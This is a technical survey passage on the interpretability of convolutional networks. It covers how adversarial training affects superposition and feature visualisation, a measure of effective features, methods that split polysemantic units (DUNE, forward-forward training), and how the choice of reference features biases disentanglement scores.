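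In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained ResNet-50s, mainly to distinguish nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. Adjusting a photograph to match a target photograph's activation vector in an ordinary network tends to leave it looking like the original. With the adversarially trained network, the adjusted photograph came to resemble the target, even when the target's class was absent from the training data.

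Adversarial training also changed feature visualisation. Engstrom and colleagues maximised single units in the layer before the classifier, without any penalty, jitter or generator. In the adversarially trained networks, this produced recognisable features instead of the usual meaningless patterns. The same features appeared when the search started from a different image, and they also appeared in the photographs that most activated the unit. This is further evidence against Offert and Bell's supposed law, because the images were legible without any constraint on them. The assumption about what people can see is now built into the training instead of the visualisation method.

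However, a clear picture does not show that a unit has only one meaning, and Engstrom and colleagues judged the pictures by eye without measuring how many concepts each unit responds to. They also cite earlier work in which adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy.

Toy models suggest one way adversarial training could also reduce entanglement. Gorton and Lewis found that these models store fewer features after such training, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes this to the models dropping non-robust features, which leaves more room for the rest. If so, adversarial training reduces entanglement by discarding information that an ordinary network would use, which would also explain a loss of accuracy. The study leaves open whether the effect makes real networks easier to interpret.

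Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the effect in trained networks. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a layer and calculated each direction's share *pᵢ* of the total activation. The number of "effective features" is

*F* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*),

and dividing it by the number of units gives their measure of superposition. If four directions each have a quarter of the activation, *F* is 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, *F* is only 2.6. In a layer with two units, these cases would score 2 and 1.3.

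Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in networks with plenty of capacity for an easy task, even as it made them harder to fool. The number fell when the task was hard or the network small. This pattern held for several architectures, including CNNs and ResNet-18, on small-image datasets. The measure relies on sparse autoencoders, so a different dictionary can give a different count, but the results are still a reason to doubt that adversarial training reliably removes superposition. Dropout lowered the number of effective features, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that AlexNet had more object detectors with dropout than without it.

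### Splitting mixed units

Recent methods are designed to avoid the loss of accuracy. *DUNE*, by Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), splits a mixed unit in a trained network into several cleaner ones. It relies on the assumption that unrelated things activate the unit through different units in the layer below.

Suppose a unit responds to dogs and violins. Its weights are 2 for a fur unit, 2 for a string unit and 1 for a unit that helps with both. The method collects the image positions that activate the unit most, calculates how much each lower unit contributed at each position, and groups positions with similar contributions. This gives a dog group and a violin group. It then creates a subunit for each group, gives the fur weight to one and the string weight to the other, and splits the shared weight equally. If a photograph of a dog gives the lower units values of 3, 0 and 1, then before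 the ReLU

- dog subunit = 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5
- violin subunit = 2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- sum = 7, as in the original unit.

Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits are at least as clean as those of the best competing methods in several networks, including the vision transformer DINOv2. The method gives people a clearer view of what feeds the unit, but it does not remove the mixing. The network adds the subunits together again before passing the result on, so later layers receive the same mixture as before and the network's answers stay exactly the same.

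*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier method for CNNs that also splits mixed units into units for single concepts. According to Bağcı and colleagues, the method needs labels and leaves a residual unit that people cannot interpret. This is direct evidence that a method can make some units less mixed by collecting the remaining mixture in another.

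Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) changed the training algorithm itself in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. They train each layer with its own objective instead of an error signal passed back from the output, and route different classes through different parts of the network. When they applied a module trained this way to CLIP's representations, its units responded to single concepts, which became more abstract in deeper layers. They also trained image classifiers from scratch and report the best results among algorithms of this type, but that comparison does not show how much accuracy one would lose by replacing ordinary training.

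### Readable by whose features

A representation can also score as less entangled because of which features were chosen for the comparison. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) demonstrates this with two small handmade networks that take two numbers, *x* and *y*. In the first, each first-layer unit detects whether *x* or *y* is positive or negative, so every unit has a single meaning. In the second, every unit combines *x* and *y*. If the features are instead taken to be *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, the second network's units each have a single meaning and the first network's units combine features. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of Locatello and colleagues' study, found that even when the factors are agreed on, different measures sometimes disagree about which representations are disentangled.

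This matters most for methods that score well on the features they were built to produce. Zhang and colleagues rewarded filters for covering one part and then measured overlap with parts, while Chen and colleagues aligned axes with concepts and then measured how well the axes ranked those concepts. Both results are improvements for someone who cares about those features. In a stronger test, people would predict the units' responses to new images, including moderate responses, and researchers would also examine the layers and axes that the method left alone.

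There is still enough evidence to conclude that convolution alone does not determine how entangled a network must be. Training can change the number of readable units without much change in accuracy, and concept whitening made some concepts readable along single axes with almost no loss of accuracy. It is not yet known whether this can be done for all the features of a large network. If it can, then entanglement is the default result of training for accuracy alone, and CNNs will be interpretable when someone designs them to be.

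Removing the entanglement through training or design would help people who build networks more than those who audit them. An auditor could add concept whitening to a company's face classifier and train it for another pass through the data, but this would produce a second network. Even if both networks gave the same answers, the new axes would describe the auditor's copy, and the auditor would still have to show that the original relies on the same features.
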